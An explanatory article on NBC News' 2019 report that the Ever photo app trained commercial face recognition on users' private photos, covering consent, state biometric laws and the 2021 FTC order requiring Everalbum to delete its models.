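# The NBC News investigation of the Ever photo app and the FTC order that followed

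## What was Ever, and what did NBC News report about it?

Ever was a photo-storage app from Everalbum, a San Francisco company. On 9 May 2019, Olivia Solon and Cyrus Farivar of NBC News reported that Everalbum was using its customers' pictures to train face recognition software, which judges whether two images show the same person. The company sold this software to other businesses under the name Ever AI and was offering it to police forces and the military. Most of the users the reporters interviewed had not known their pictures were being used to train it.

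Ever attracted users with free storage, which Everalbum advertised as "free, unlimited private backup of all your life's memories" (BetaNews, *Photo storage app Ever is using millions of users' photos*, 2019). Users could upload pictures from their phones and from Facebook, Instagram or Dropbox accounts, then delete them from their phones. Backup was free at somewhat reduced resolution, but the company charged for full resolution, according to an early profile, Business Insider's *Everalbum is a quietly successful photo app*. About 12 million people installed the app, according to *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, the complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, later brought against the company. In February 2017 Everalbum added Friends, a feature that grouped a user's pictures by the faces in them and let the user tag each face with a name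 ("Jane") or an alias ("Mom").

Solon had reported on the subject two months earlier, in a story about IBM. Price (2019) writes in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* that in January 2019 IBM released a collection of nearly a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with notes on each person's appearance. IBM wanted to correct for older collections that held mostly light-skinned men, according to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, an online entry on the dataset. The photographers had published their pictures under Creative Commons licences, which give permission for reuse in advance, but many had never imagined this use, and the people in the pictures had not agreed to anything. IBM replied that the project was for research and had no commercial purpose, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019).

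Everalbum could not have given either defence, because its customers had put their pictures in private albums and it was building a product for sale. Privacy International's *Cloud Storage App 'Ever' Has Been Weaponising Peoples' Photos* contrasted Everalbum with companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which trained on publicly available datasets, and added that the albums also included users' friends and relatives, who had never signed up for anything. Solon and two NBC colleagues could offer Flickr users a form for checking whether IBM's collection included their pictures, because that collection was in circulation, but nobody outside Everalbum could do the same for Ever's users.

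The trade press had already reported the practice. VentureBeat's *Ever takes on Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others* (2017) reported at Ever AI's launch that the service relied on more than 12 billion photos from the app. Doug Aley, then the company's chief revenue officer and by 2019 its chief executive, said at the time that "the data will train phenomenal models". He spoke just as openly to Fortune in March 2019. Solon and Farivar mainly added the users' side, by asking the people who had uploaded the photos.

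### How an album trains a face-recognition model

Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, over many example images, until the model does its task well. In the usual preparation described in *A Survey of Face Recognition* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2022), software finds the face in a picture, crops to it, and often shifts the crop so that the features sit in standard positions. The model then converts the crop into a face embedding, a list of numbers that software can compare with the list from another picture. Everalbum's help page described the embedding to users as "a string of numbers". The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* later gave the term a wider legal meaning, covering any data derived even partly from an image of someone's face.

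Before training, the embeddings are useless. Two pictures of one woman may come out further apart than pictures of two strangers. Training corrects this with examples in which somebody has already settled who is who. One well-documented recipe comes from Google, where Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, reduced each face to 128 numbers and trained on pictures in sets of three. Two of the pictures (a and p) show the same person, and the remaining one (n) shows somebody else. If d is the squared distance between two embeddings, the model passes when

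d(a, p) + 0.2 < d(a, n)

so the matching picture has to be closer than the non-matching one, with 0.2 to spare. When the model fails, the penalty is d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2, and the training software shifts the model's internal numbers a little in the direction that lowers the total penalty.

Suppose one Ever user tags 40 photos "Mom" and another 40 "Jane". The Mom photos alone make 780 matching pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and pairing Mom photos with Jane photos makes 1,600 non-matching pairs. Eighty photos of 80 strangers would make 3,160 non-matching pairs and no matching ones. To illustrate the penalty with invented distances for three of the user's photos, suppose Mom in the kitchen is 0.9 from Mom in a sunhat but only 0.8 from Jane. The penalty is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the model is adjusted slightly. If, after many adjustments, the distances are 0.5 and 1.0, the condition holds and these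 three photos have no further effect.

Repeated pictures of the same person are useful for training face recognition, especially if they look different from one another. Schroff and colleagues put around 40 faces of each person into a training batch and searched for difficult non-matches, since easy examples contribute nothing. A family album presumably has plenty of difficult non-matches too, such as sisters and cousins. Developers who have too few pictures of someone add altered copies with noise, blur or changed colours, as Wang and colleagues note. Everalbum had little need to do this. "We have consumers who tag the same person in thousands of different scenarios," Aley told Jeff John Roberts of Fortune, mentioning shadows and hats. BREAKERMAG's *Tech Companies Are Using Your Face to Build a Nightmarish Dystopia* (2019) picked up the interview six weeks before the NBC story. The FTC later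 said that the company's scripts selected faces only where a tagged person had some minimum number of images.

Ever AI's press releases don't describe its training method, so it is unclear whether the company used Google's. Other developers train a model to sort faces into a fixed list of known people, then take the embedding from an inner layer. This method also requires pictures labelled by person.

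A trained face recognition model works on people who were never in the users' albums. For example, a business customer can store face embeddings of its own staff. When somebody comes to the door, the software computes a new embedding and checks whether it is close enough to a stored one. The users' photos stay on Everalbum's servers, and the customer gets a model whose internal numbers come partly from training on those photos.

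*Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry* (2026) examines how much a model's embeddings reveal about which people were in its training set. The gap between those people and everyone else widens during training, most for models trained on few people and only modestly for models trained on 100,000. Everalbum presumably used photos of many people, so any trace of one user's mother in its model would probably be faint.

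### The evidence

The company's own advertising supports much of the story. In a May 2018 press release, Ever AI (2018) boasted of training on more than 13 billion photos and videos, which it called the largest tagged dataset anyone had used for such a product. Ever AI (2017) was more explicit about the source of the pictures in an earlier release, which named "Ever's consumer data set", mentioned users in 95 countries, and listed finding a face in a crowd among the uses for law enforcement.

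By 2019, Ever AI's website offered cities "fully integrated identity networks", according to Engadget's *Ever quietly trained facial recognition AI using its photo storage app*. The website also advertised the 13 billion files without mentioning that they came from a photo app. NBC found that the company was marketing real-time face surveillance to police for use on video feeds and body cameras. The company also promised that its software could "enhance surveillance capabilities" and "identify and act on threats", phrases that Tom's Guide's *Smile! This Free Photo Storage Service Used Millions of Faces* repeated from NBC's report.

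The numbers need some care because they come from the company's advertising. The December 2017 release cites tens of millions of users, while VentureBeat had reported 11 million three months earlier. The company also may not have trained on all 13 billion files it said it held, and the FTC later put the number of faces in the training sets in the millions. The advertising is still good evidence that the app's pictures trained the commercial product, since the company had no obvious reason to invent that.

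According to Security Sales & Integration's *Photo Storage App Built Facial Recognition Tool With User Photos*, Aley also confirmed the claim to the reporters. He explained that when users turned on the feature that groups pictures of the same person, the face-recognition technology trained itself on the results, and that the company then used this technology in its commercial products.

Solon and Farivar spoke to seven Ever users, most of whom did not know that the app used photos to train facial recognition software. One of them, the photographer Sarah Puchinsky-Roxey, had been unaware of any face recognition in the app. PYMNTS's *Storage App Used Photos To Train Facial Recognition Software* quoted her as finding it "kind of creepy", since she kept pictures there of her two children and of friends who had never consented. The interviews show that an ordinary customer, even a professional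 photographer, could use the app without finding out, but seven are too few to show what share of 12 million people did not know.

Outside lawyers strongly criticised Ever. Jacob Snow, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, called its conduct an "egregious violation of people's privacy". He argued in the ACLU of Northern California's *Your Personal Information is Yours, Not the Raw Material for Surveillance Technology* that a company that collects private photos for one purpose should get permission before using them for an entirely different one. Snow's organisation campaigns against face surveillance, so his view was predictable, though the principle does not depend on who states it. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, told NBC that "the idea that users have given real consent of any kind is laughable", a remark that MacSurfer carried. Schultz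 also described the product as one "sold to the military and law enforcement", which went further than what NBC had found.

NBC also reported Aley's statement that Ever AI did not share users' photos, or any identifying information about them, with its customers. The FTC later accepted that Everalbum had shared no photos or personal information with those customers. As of May 2019, Ever AI had signed contracts only with private companies, not with any police force or military body. The best known of these companies was SoftBank Robotics, which announced in October 2017 that its humanoid robot Pepper would use Ever AI's software to greet customers by name (SoftBank Robotics, 2017).

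### Why a photo app went into face recognition

Aley gave NBC a blunt reason for the change of business. Free storage plus paid extras such as $11.99 photo books "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business", in the words that The Register's *Photo 'memories' storage biz Ever uses family snaps to train facial recognition* (2019) quoted. He meant that it would never grow at the rate venture-capital investors look for. The company later blamed the big technology firms, whose competing photo services it could not match, in Paravision's *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service*. (Paravision is the later name of Ever AI.)

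Ever turned to selling face recognition to businesses during 2017. In July the identity-checking company Pinn announced that it would build Ever's face recognition into its own product, and the accompanying description of Ever already mentioned growing demand from business developers. On 20 September the company launched Ever AI and announced a $16 million funding round led by Icon Ventures. The Register later reported that the funding came after the change of direction, but VentureBeat reported both together on launch day, so the investors were probably backing the new business as well as the old one.

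### The denial

Aley's statements to the press in May 2019 are hard to reconcile. He had told NBC that the app's photos trained the algorithm behind the commercial product. Then, in an email to CNET, he called NBC's report inaccurate and said that the company was not using images from the Ever app to train face recognition on the Ever AI side. CNET's *Ever app trained facial recognition tech on users' photos, report says* paraphrases this denial, so it may have lost some of the nuance in Aley's wording.

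He made a different claim to The Register, which quoted him directly. He said that "no user information of any kind" went from the app to business customers, including "vectors or mathematical representations of the images", meaning face embeddings. All of this can be true of a company that trains on its users' photos and sells only the finished model. Engadget received a similar reply, that the AI business sold ways to use its technology and did not sell data.

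The email to CNET may have been equally narrow. If the app's engineers trained the models and Ever AI only sold them, then no images were being used "on the Ever AI side", and the statement would be accurate but beside the point. The FTC's account also leaves open the possibility that the photos were not yet being used for the business product, since the only dataset it ties directly to that product dates from August 2019, three months after the email. But the company's press releases from 2017 and 2018 count against both readings, because they advertised the app's photos as what made the commercial software good. In 2020 Paravision acknowledged that its use of this data to train models for consumers and businesses alike had caused "confusion".

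Aley's denial also conflicted with Ever's privacy policy, as Tom's Guide pointed out that week. In the policy, which Ever had reworded in April after NBC contacted it, the company said it might do what Aley was now denying.

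## Had Ever's users agreed to this?

Ever's users had agreed to let the company store their photos. Grouping those photos by face is a different use, and using them to train a product for sale is another. A parent might like an album that collects every picture of a daughter and still object to those pictures improving software offered to the police. Everalbum began asking most users about face grouping only in April 2019, more than two years after the grouping started, and it didn't mention the training when it asked.

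### When users got a choice

According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum turned on face recognition for every user of the mobile app when it launched the Friends feature in February 2017, and gave them no way to turn it off. How it treated users after that depended on where they lived.

| Period | Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| From February 2017 | On, with no off switch | On, with no off switch |
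| From May 2018 | Off until the user clicks "Yes" | On, with no off switch |
| From April 2019 | Off until the user clicks "Yes" | Off until the user clicks "Yes" |

Users who got the question also got a setting, so they could change their minds later.

NBC called face tagging "opt-in", and an Atlantic article, republished by Nextgov as *The AI Supply Chain Runs on Ignorance* (2019), said that Ever's users had opted in to face recognition. In May 2019 face recognition was opt-in, but for most users it had been so for only a few weeks. Users had always chosen whether to add a name to a face, which may explain the confusion.

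According to FTC staff, Everalbum told users in a pop-up that it used face recognition "to automatically create albums of you and your friends" and asked if they wanted this, offering the buttons "Yes" and "No thanks". The pop-up did not mention the business product. Yet for the training dataset it compiled in August 2019, which the FTC ties to the commercial software, Everalbum took faces only from users who had clicked "Yes" or turned on the setting. People who wanted the albums were therefore also letting the company train software for sale, and they could have known this only by reading the privacy policy closely.

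About 25% of the roughly 300,000 users who answered the question turned face recognition off. FTC staff took this as a sign that consumers care about the technology. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, was probably referring to the same figure when he wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) that the company had "clear evidence" that many users did not want face recognition. That seems fair, since a quarter is a large share to turn down a free feature when the question mentions only its convenience.

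The figure doesn't measure how many would have refused to let their photos train a commercial product, because Everalbum never asked them. Given how NBC's interviewees reacted, that share would presumably have been higher. The figure also doesn't cover all of Ever's users. The 300,000 are 2.5% of the 12 million people who had installed the app, and those who ignored the pop-up or had stopped using Ever may have felt differently.

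### Why some users got the choice first

The places on the early list all had laws on biometric data, as Cooley's *FTC Requires App Developer to Obtain Users’ Express Consent* (2021) points out. Biometric data are measurements of the body that can identify someone, such as a fingerprint or the geometry of a face. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, the month the pop-up first appeared. The United States had no equivalent federal law, so American users' protection depended on which state they lived in.

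Illinois had the strictest rules. It passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after the bankruptcy of a fingerprint-scanning company, Pay By Touch, left thousands of customers wondering what would happen to their data. *Walton v. Everalbum, Inc* (2020), a complaint by an Ever user, sets out the act's terms. Before collecting someone's biometric data, a company must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long, and get a written release. The company may not profit from the data at all. People can sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. It is doubtful that a pop-up that mentioned albums but not training would have met the requirement to state the purpose.

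The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures their face geometry for a commercial purpose. A later version, on FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, adds that a company faces the law's penalties if it captures biometric identifiers to train an AI system and then uses them for certain other commercial purposes.

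Washington's law is looser. Its legislature declared in *RCW 19.375.900* (2017) that it wanted businesses to get consent before "changing the use" of someone's biometric identifiers, which is close to what critics said Everalbum had failed to do. But the operative text, *Chapter 19.375 RCW* (Washington State Legislature, 2017), only requires a company to give notice, obtain consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use. The law also excludes photographs and data generated from them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017) thought this might exempt photo-storage sites that tag faces, in which case Everalbum gave its Washington users more than the law required. Individuals can't sue under either the Texas or the Washington law, according to another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

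Chopra wrote that Everalbum "took greater care" with people in the three states and that its deception "targeted Americans who live in states with no specific state law protections". Because of this difference, he urged Congress not to override state privacy laws with a weaker federal one. EPIC (2021), a privacy advocacy group, likewise argued that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. "Targeted" may be too strong, since the FTC's facts are consistent with a company that gave users a choice only where it thought the law required one. Doug Aley, the chief executive, came close to saying so when he told NBC that everyone now had the pop-up "whether it is legally required or not".

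Evie Mae, 18, one of the users NBC interviewed, was in the United Kingdom, which was still in the EU, so she should have had a choice about face recognition from May 2018. Mariah Hall, 19, whom NBC also interviewed, was a student in Mississippi who had used Ever for five years. She had no such choice until April 2019. When Everalbum compiled a training dataset in June 2018, it left out users whose IP addresses placed them in the EU, Illinois, Texas or Washington, so Hall's photos were eligible.

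Lynette Walton, an Illinois user of the service since about 2017, filed a class action in federal court in California on 2 October 2020, on behalf of everyone whose faceprints the company had obtained while they lived in Illinois. She alleged that Everalbum had captured her faceprint without telling her why or getting a written release, and had profited by training its commercial products on it. She asked for $5,000 per violation. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges biometric privacy violations from face recognition algorithm training* noted that it was unclear whether the Illinois act covers training at all, because the process does not identify anyone, and that the company might argue that nothing had happened in Illinois.

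The FTC's complaint, released three months later, supports Walton on one point but seems to weaken her claim about training. Everalbum had run face recognition on Illinois users' photos by default for about 15 months, apparently without anything like a written release. But by the FTC's account, the company left Illinois users out of its training datasets in 2018 and included only people who had turned face recognition on in August 2019. Only the fall 2017 dataset could have included Illinois users without their agreement, and Everalbum discarded the resulting technology after testing it.

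Grouping photos by face can be expensive under the Illinois act, even for a company that never sells face recognition. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature, according to Techlicious. The OECD's *Apple Faces $32.5 Billion Lawsuit Over Photos App's AI Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that by August 2026 a court had let a $32.5 billion class action against Apple over its Photos app go forward. Apple says nobody could reconstruct a face from the data it uses to organise albums, and that it does not link the data to a name or an Apple ID.

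### The privacy policy before and after April 2019

For most users, then, any agreement to the training had to come from the privacy policy. NBC News' *Millions of people uploaded photos to the Ever app* (2019) compared the old and new versions. In the old one, Everalbum said it used face recognition to sort users' files and let them share pictures "with the right people". It added, in a single line, that their files "may be used to help improve and train our products and these technologies".

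"These technologies" meant face recognition, so an attentive reader could have learned that Everalbum trained it on customers' files. But someone who knew Ever as a place to keep photos would naturally take "our products" to mean the photo app.

NBC first contacted the company around 8 April 2019 and asked that month whether users had consented to the training of software that could be sold to the police and the military. On 15 April the company added a sentence disclosing that it might use some of the technologies in separate products for business customers, including its "enterprise face recognition offerings", but would not use customers' "files and personal information" in them.

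The new version is better, but the reader still has to combine two sentences to learn that the files train technology that goes into the business products. The assurance at the end makes this harder. It is accurate if it means that the company doesn't hand over anyone's photos, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the photos have nothing to do with those products. The Register also noticed that the policy did not mention Ever AI.

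### The company's defence

Aley told NBC that Ever was open with users about face recognition being part of its mission. He called the privacy policy and terms of service "very clear and well articulated" and free of legalese. When NBC asked whether the company could better explain the link to Ever AI, he said no. Jason Schultz, the New York University law professor, replied that it was not enough to bury such language in a 2,500-word policy that most users do not read.

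Aley was right that the old line wasn't legalese, since it was short and used ordinary words, but it was vague. In December 2017, by contrast, Ever AI had explicitly told prospective business customers that it trained the product on Ever's consumer photos. In the Atlantic article, Mary Gray, a researcher at Microsoft, described the usual approach to consent as "I've taken it and I'm letting you know I've taken it". Before April 2019, Everalbum had hardly let its users know.

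Aley also argued that unhappy users could leave, or stay and tell the company not to train models on their photos. He said these options "are available to consumers today and always have been". Leaving did keep a user's photos out of training datasets compiled afterwards, because Everalbum's scripts skipped deactivated accounts. But the company kept those users' photos on its servers until at least October 2019, according to the FTC, and leaving did not affect datasets it had already compiled.

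The claim that users could always stay and opt out is harder to defend, because the FTC alleges that most of them had no setting to turn off face recognition before April 2019. Aley may have meant that they could opt out by email. The FTC quotes, without a date, a passage of the privacy policy that invited users to write in if they no longer wanted the company to use their information for services such as Friends or face recognition. That offer concerned features of the app, and users would have had to know about the training to write in about it.

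He made a similar argument to The Register, saying that there was "nothing hidden" about Ever's use of face recognition to organise photos and that users could choose whether to use the feature. The part about organising photos was true, but The Register's story was about training. According to Boing Boing's *Ever, an "unlimited photo storage app," secretly fed its users' photos* (2019), he also emailed the site twice to claim that a notice at sign-up had covered the training. Boing Boing replied that the notice asked people only whether they wanted to use face recognition.

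Aley also said he had never heard any complaints. That may well be true, but most of the seven users NBC interviewed didn't know about the practice, so they were unlikely to complain about it. The photographer Sarah Puchinsky-Roxey deleted the app once the reporters told her.

Aley denied that NBC had prompted the new wording. In an email he credited "several recent stories" and added that the old policy had covered the company and its customers well. Recent stories had appeared, such as BREAKERMAG's write-up of his Fortune interview on 27 March, 19 days before the change. But the trade press had reported the practice as early as 2017 without prompting such a change, and the new sentence appeared a week after NBC's first contact and addressed what NBC was asking about. NBC's questions probably contributed to the change, perhaps along with the Fortune story.

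### The people who never used Ever

Even a clear pop-up would have reached only the account holder, not the other people in the photos. Everalbum dealt with their consent in a help article it posted in July 2018, which told users that by turning on face recognition they were confirming "the approval of everyone featured in your photos and videos". Few users can have collected those approvals. Most users couldn't turn the feature on or off at that point, and the FTC made this mismatch between the article and the app part of its case.

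A friend whom a user had tagged as "Jane" would have had trouble finding out about the tag, because other Ever users could not see it. Illinois law requires a company to notify the person whose face it scans and get a release from them, whoever uploaded the picture. Brian Norberg had already sued the photo service Shutterfly on this basis, Biometric Update reported. He said he had never used Shutterfly, but that someone else had uploaded his picture and tagged it with his name, after which the service recognised him in new photos. The Facebook suit began in 2015 as a complaint on behalf of both users and non-users, according to *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms that brought the case.

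Everalbum's precautions did not cover these people. When it left Illinois out of the June 2018 dataset, it relied on the account holder's IP address, so a woman in Chicago could still have ended up in the training data if she was tagged and appeared often enough in her Mississippi cousin's album.

Children were in much the same position. Everalbum filtered three of the four datasets to remove faces that its software classified as under 13. This left in teenagers and any younger children the software misclassified as 13 or older. The fourth dataset had no age filter.

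## What did the FTC allege, and what did it order?

The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading Ever's users about whether they controlled face recognition in the app and whether the company deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had trained on users' photos, although the FTC had not charged the company over using those photos to train a commercial product.

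Both counts against Everalbum alleged deception under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Roughly, a company deceives consumers when it states or implies something likely to mislead them about a matter they care about. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. An unfairness claim can cover conduct that involves no false statement, but the FTC has to show substantial injury to consumers.

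No court tested the allegations, because the case ended in a consent order. Everalbum accepted the order's requirements and gave up its right to challenge them in court, but neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's commissioners can issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof. Still, much of the detail in this complaint probably came from Everalbum's own records, since outsiders could hardly have known which users its scripts skipped.

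The FTC announced the proposed settlement on 11 January 2021, after a 5–0 vote, and took public comments until 24 February. The commissioners then voted 4–0 to make it final. Singer and Goodyear, two lawyers at the firm Weil, date the approval to 6 May in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), and the FTC (2021) announced it the next day.

NBC's story plausibly prompted the investigation, since it made the practice widely known, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The FTC's complaint, press releases and letters do not mention the story or explain what led the agency to Everalbum. In his statement, Chopra cited a New York Times article about Flickr as press coverage of photo apps and surveillance. JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc*, a case note by a Harvard law student, credits NBC with first reporting the practice but does not claim that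 the FTC acted because of it.

### The four training datasets

Everalbum launched the Friends feature with publicly available face recognition technology, then began developing its own. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Everalbum used millions of faces from Ever users' photos to compile four training datasets between September 2017 and August 2019. Each also included faces from public datasets. The company's scripts skipped faces that were blurry, too small or duplicates.

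| Dataset | Ever users left out, besides deactivated accounts | What became of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | No exclusion by location or consent | Everalbum tested and discarded it |
| April 2018 | Users with IP addresses in the US or EU | Everalbum tested and discarded it |
| June 2018 | Users with IP addresses in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU | Everalbum submitted it for government accuracy testing |
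| August 2019 | Anyone who had not clicked "Yes" or turned on the setting | Everalbum used it in the app and the business product |

Everalbum set its strictest location limit in April 2018, when it trained a model without American or European users. Two months later it again included Americans outside the three states with biometric laws. The FTC doesn't explain either decision. The April model may have performed poorly, but Everalbum also discarded its 2017 model, which had no location limit, so both may just have been early attempts.

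The company submitted its June 2018 model to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that compares face recognition software from different developers. The Register noted that by May 2019 Ever AI's website was advertising a NIST ranking as the most accurate American company. Biometric Update's *Ever AI under fire for using photo app images* reported that the company used its NIST results to present itself as a Western challenger to Chinese and Russian firms. Those results probably came from the June 2018 model. If so, photos from users who could not turn face recognition off were helping the company win customers, whether or not that model was in the product.

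The FTC's account supports NBC's central finding that Everalbum used app photos to develop face recognition it sold to businesses. But Aley had told NBC that the technology trained itself when users grouped pictures of the same person, which sounds like a continuous process, whereas the FTC describes four separate rounds of training. Both may be right, since users could have tagged photos continuously while the company collected the tags only occasionally.

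The complaint does not settle which model Ever AI was selling when NBC published its story, three months before the only dataset that the FTC ties directly to the business product. Everalbum had discarded the models from 2017 and April 2018, so the product presumably used either the June 2018 model or one trained without Ever's photos. The June 2018 model is more likely, because the company had thought it good enough to send to NIST and Aley had confirmed to NBC that users' photos trained the commercial software. If the product did use that model, NBC's finding was more serious for users, because people in the June 2018 dataset, unlike those in the August 2019 dataset, had not agreed even to face recognition for albums.

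The complaint also doesn't fit well with Ever AI's boasts in December 2017 and May 2018 about training on the app's photos. According to the FTC, the only models Everalbum had built from those photos by then were ones that it tested and discarded. Either the company advertised something its product did not yet contain, or the FTC left out some uses of the photos.

### The two counts

The face recognition count concerns a July 2018 help article in which Everalbum told users that by turning face recognition on, "you are letting us know that it's ok" to use the face embeddings. The FTC read this as an implied promise that face recognition stayed off until the user turned it on. For users outside the three states and the EU, that was false until April 2019.

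This count therefore covers about nine months. Everalbum ran face recognition by default for 17 months before it posted the article, but the FTC did not charge the default itself. By the logic of the count, the company would have been better off never publishing the article. The law firm Perkins Coie writes in *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) that the FTC often uses deception charges to target practices it dislikes, even when the misleading words appear only in a help page and the company shows no apparent intent to deceive.

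Another count concerned deleted accounts. Users who chose to deactivate saw a warning that they would "permanently lose access" to their photos and albums (337 photos and 21 albums in the FTC's example). A second message, above a "DELETE" button, warned that the company could not undo this. When customers wrote in to ask, staff replied in multiple instances that deactivating would "permanently delete all photos and videos" in the account.

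The FTC alleges that Everalbum kept the photos and videos of every deactivated account until at least October 2019. It then began deleting the contents of accounts that had been deactivated for more than three months. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, or 0.3% of the 12 million who installed the app, though some of them presumably left after the practice changed. Sarah Puchinsky-Roxey, the photographer who deleted the app after talking to NBC, would have been affected if she had also deactivated her account.

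Everalbum's staff replies were false, and its privacy policy did not disclose that the company would keep everything indefinitely. The company could have defended some of its other wording. "Lose access" was literally true, and in the policy the company promised only to "try to delete" information and warned of delays and backups. FTC staff drew the lesson that making photos inaccessible to the customer does not count as deleting them.

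### Why the order reached the models

The FTC described the training in six paragraphs of its complaint but did not charge it as a violation in either count. Perkins Coie, a law firm, called this unusual. The FTC often adds terms that go beyond the alleged violation, a practice lawyers call "fencing in", but it seldom describes uncharged conduct at such length or bases so much of the remedy on it. The complaint does not allege that the training went beyond what Everalbum had told its customers, though the World Privacy Forum (2021), a research and advocacy group, read it that way.

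The FTC did not explain why it left the training out of the charges. A deception count would have had to address the vague line about training in the old privacy policy. An unfairness count would have required proof of injury, which Perkins Coie suspected the FTC doubted it could provide. The harm to someone whose photo slightly adjusted a model's internal numbers is hard to quantify.

The dates also make it hard to connect the models to the deception that the FTC did charge. Everalbum compiled none of the four datasets while the help article was misleading users. It compiled three before the article appeared and the last after every user had a choice, using photos from people who had said yes. Photos in deactivated accounts don't provide a link either, because the scripts skipped those accounts. At most, some people may have kept uploading because they believed the article or expected they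 could delete their photos later, and some of those photos may have ended up in the August 2019 dataset.

Chopra nevertheless defended the deletion because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He argued that the FTC had previously let companies keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data", and he called the new approach "an important course correction". He cited settlements with Google and Facebook, which the commissioners had approved in 3–2 votes and which let both companies keep their algorithms. Google paid $170 million over children's data collected through YouTube, and Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order, according to JOLT Digest.

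Rebecca Slaughter, who became the FTC's acting chair soon after the settlement was announced, compared the remedy to making a company hand back money it earned through deceptive marketing. In remarks that Singer and Goodyear quote, she said violators should give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits". This makes sense as deterrence, because a company that has already trained a model may no longer need the photos and would lose little if it had to delete only those.

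But the argument holds only if the company wrongfully obtained the data for the purpose of training, which the FTC had not charged. This hardly mattered in a settlement, because Everalbum agreed to the terms. If the company had fought the case, it could have asked what a misleading help article had to do with models trained on photos it collected before writing the article. Perkins Coie believed this was the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete models, though the agency's 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already covered algorithms.

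### What Everalbum had to do

The order prohibits Everalbum from misrepresenting how it collects, uses, keeps or deletes personal information, and how far consumers can control this. Before using a consumer's biometric information to create a face embedding or train a face recognition model, the company must disclose every purpose it has for that information and obtain the person's express consent. The disclosure must be "difficult to miss" and separate from any privacy policy or terms of use.

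Neither the reworded privacy policy of April 2019 nor the pop-up would have met this standard. The FTC did not charge the company with failing to disclose the training, but it required proper disclosure from then on.

The consent rule requires consent only from the user who uploaded a picture, so a friend who appears in it has no say. The rule also covers only information the company collects through consumer software, and Ever had closed in 2020. In Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*, a company representative said that the order "reflects a change that has already taken place" and that the model released in September 2020 used no data from Ever's users.

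The FTC set separate terms for photos, embeddings and models:

| What Everalbum had to delete | Which ones | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | Those of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings | Those from users who had not expressly agreed to their creation | 90 days |
| Models and algorithms | All those developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric information | 90 days |

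The order calls the models and algorithms "Affected Work Product". Everalbum had to confirm the deletion of each kind of material in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep anything it was otherwise legally required to keep, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Lynette Walton's class action might have been one reason to keep material, but Singer and Goodyear report that it settled on 1 February 2021, before the order became final.

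The order let Everalbum keep face embeddings from users who had consented to face recognition, but not models trained on their photos. If a user clicked "Yes" in May 2019, Everalbum could keep the embeddings of the faces in her photos. It still had to destroy the August 2019 model, even though all the Ever users whose photos were used to train it had agreed to face recognition. The FTC did not explain this difference. One justification is that users had agreed to albums, which need embeddings, but not to the training of a commercial product. Chopra described the order more narrowly, as covering technologies enhanced by "improperly obtained photos", but the order's definition contains no such condition.

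The order's phrase "in part" set no minimum, so Everalbum would have had to delete a model trained mostly on public datasets even if Ever's users had contributed only a little of the training data. The order was less strict about photos, and did not require Everalbum to delete those of people who had stopped using the app without deactivating their accounts.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a legal group that favours free markets, said the order left open questions, including whether Everalbum could rebuild its models with properly obtained data. The order doesn't forbid this, and although the company had to give up the trained models, its engineers kept what they had learned from building them. The foundation also asked whether Everalbum had to delete models built with wrongly obtained information that isn't biometric. The order's definition suggests it didn't, but this would have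 made little difference to face recognition, since the order counts photographs of identifiable people as biometric information.

The order lasts 20 years, and longer if the government sues over a violation. For the first ten years, Everalbum must give a copy of the order to its directors and relevant managers and create records that show its compliance. The FTC can demand further reports, interview willing employees and pose as a customer.

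### Why there was no fine

Everalbum paid nothing under the settlement. The FTC can't seek civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, and it had never brought a case against the company before. According to the FTC, Everalbum may have to pay up to $43,280 for each violation of the order.

Chopra called the lack of a penalty "unfortunate" and partly blamed the FTC itself. Under Section 18 of the act, the commissioners could have turned their many past settlements on personal data into a formal rule, whose first violation can bring penalties, but they had not done so. In its official replies to the public, the FTC instead urged Congress to pass a law allowing penalties for first offences. The two positions are compatible, but Chopra's meant that the agency did not have to wait for Congress.

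The FTC might also have tried to take back the company's gains, but Perkins Coie noted in January 2021 that the Supreme Court was reviewing the agency's authority to do so. The amount would have been hard to calculate in any case, because Ever's users gave the company mostly photos.

### What the public asked for

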